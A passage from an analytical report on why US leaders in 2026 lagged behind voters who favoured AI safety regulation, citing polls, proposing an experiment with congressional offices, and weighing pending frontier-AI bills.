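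The same thing could easily happen with AI, because companies, unlike ordinary voters, employ lobbyists to discuss bills with congressional staff. But this would explain the gap only if leaders believed that most voters wanted light regulation, and if those leaders changed course once they learned otherwise.

The most prominent leaders probably knew about the public's doubts. Sacks complained about pessimism in January, so he evidently knew that the public was uneasy. Ball, who helped write the administration's policy, said openly that Republican voters were not persuaded. Congressional staff correctly judged that few voters would treat AI as a top issue, but it is unclear from their answers whether they knew how many people wanted rules.

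Trump is a less clear case. Zapler writes that the worse Trump's poll numbers become, the more he insists that people agree with him. He may believe this, or he may say it because it is useful. Leaders who think a conspiracy has manufactured public concern can also know the poll results and still dismiss them because they assume the concern will soon disappear. They would then be misjudging how durable public opinion is, and another poll showing a large majority would be unlikely to change their minds.

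Researchers could test the second condition by asking congressional offices to estimate support for AI safety rules in their own districts, then giving a random half the actual figures. If the informed offices became more likely to support such rules, misjudgment would be part of the cause. If they didn't change their positions, their convictions, their donors, or the low importance of the issue would be better explanations.

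### Whether the gap was closing in December 2026

By the autumn of 2026, leaders had more political reason to support rules. In April, voters had been almost evenly divided over which party would handle AI better. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, published on September 22, found that nearly two-thirds of voters wanted AI regulation and that Democrats had a significant advantage on the issue. In October, Navigator Research found only a small Democratic advantage, with many people unsure or trusting neither party. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* reported that a large survey of political battlegrounds found overwhelming support for a federal AI agency and a government-designed safety test.

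The bills before Congress in December to regulate frontier AI, the most powerful systems, suggest that some lawmakers wanted to act on voters' views. They are weak evidence that Congress as a whole had moved toward the voters, because a single member can introduce a bill that has no chance of passing. Any bill not enacted before the new Congress met in January 2027 would expire.

A committee vote would be better evidence, particularly if Republicans supported the bill despite Trump's opposition to strict rules. His willingness to work with Democrats on safeguards made a compromise more likely, but Congress could pass one without closing the gap between national leaders and voters. For example, a law might bar states from regulating AI and replace their rules with only voluntary national standards. Trump could call those standards guardrails, but most voters in the polls wanted mandatory safety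 requirements for companies.
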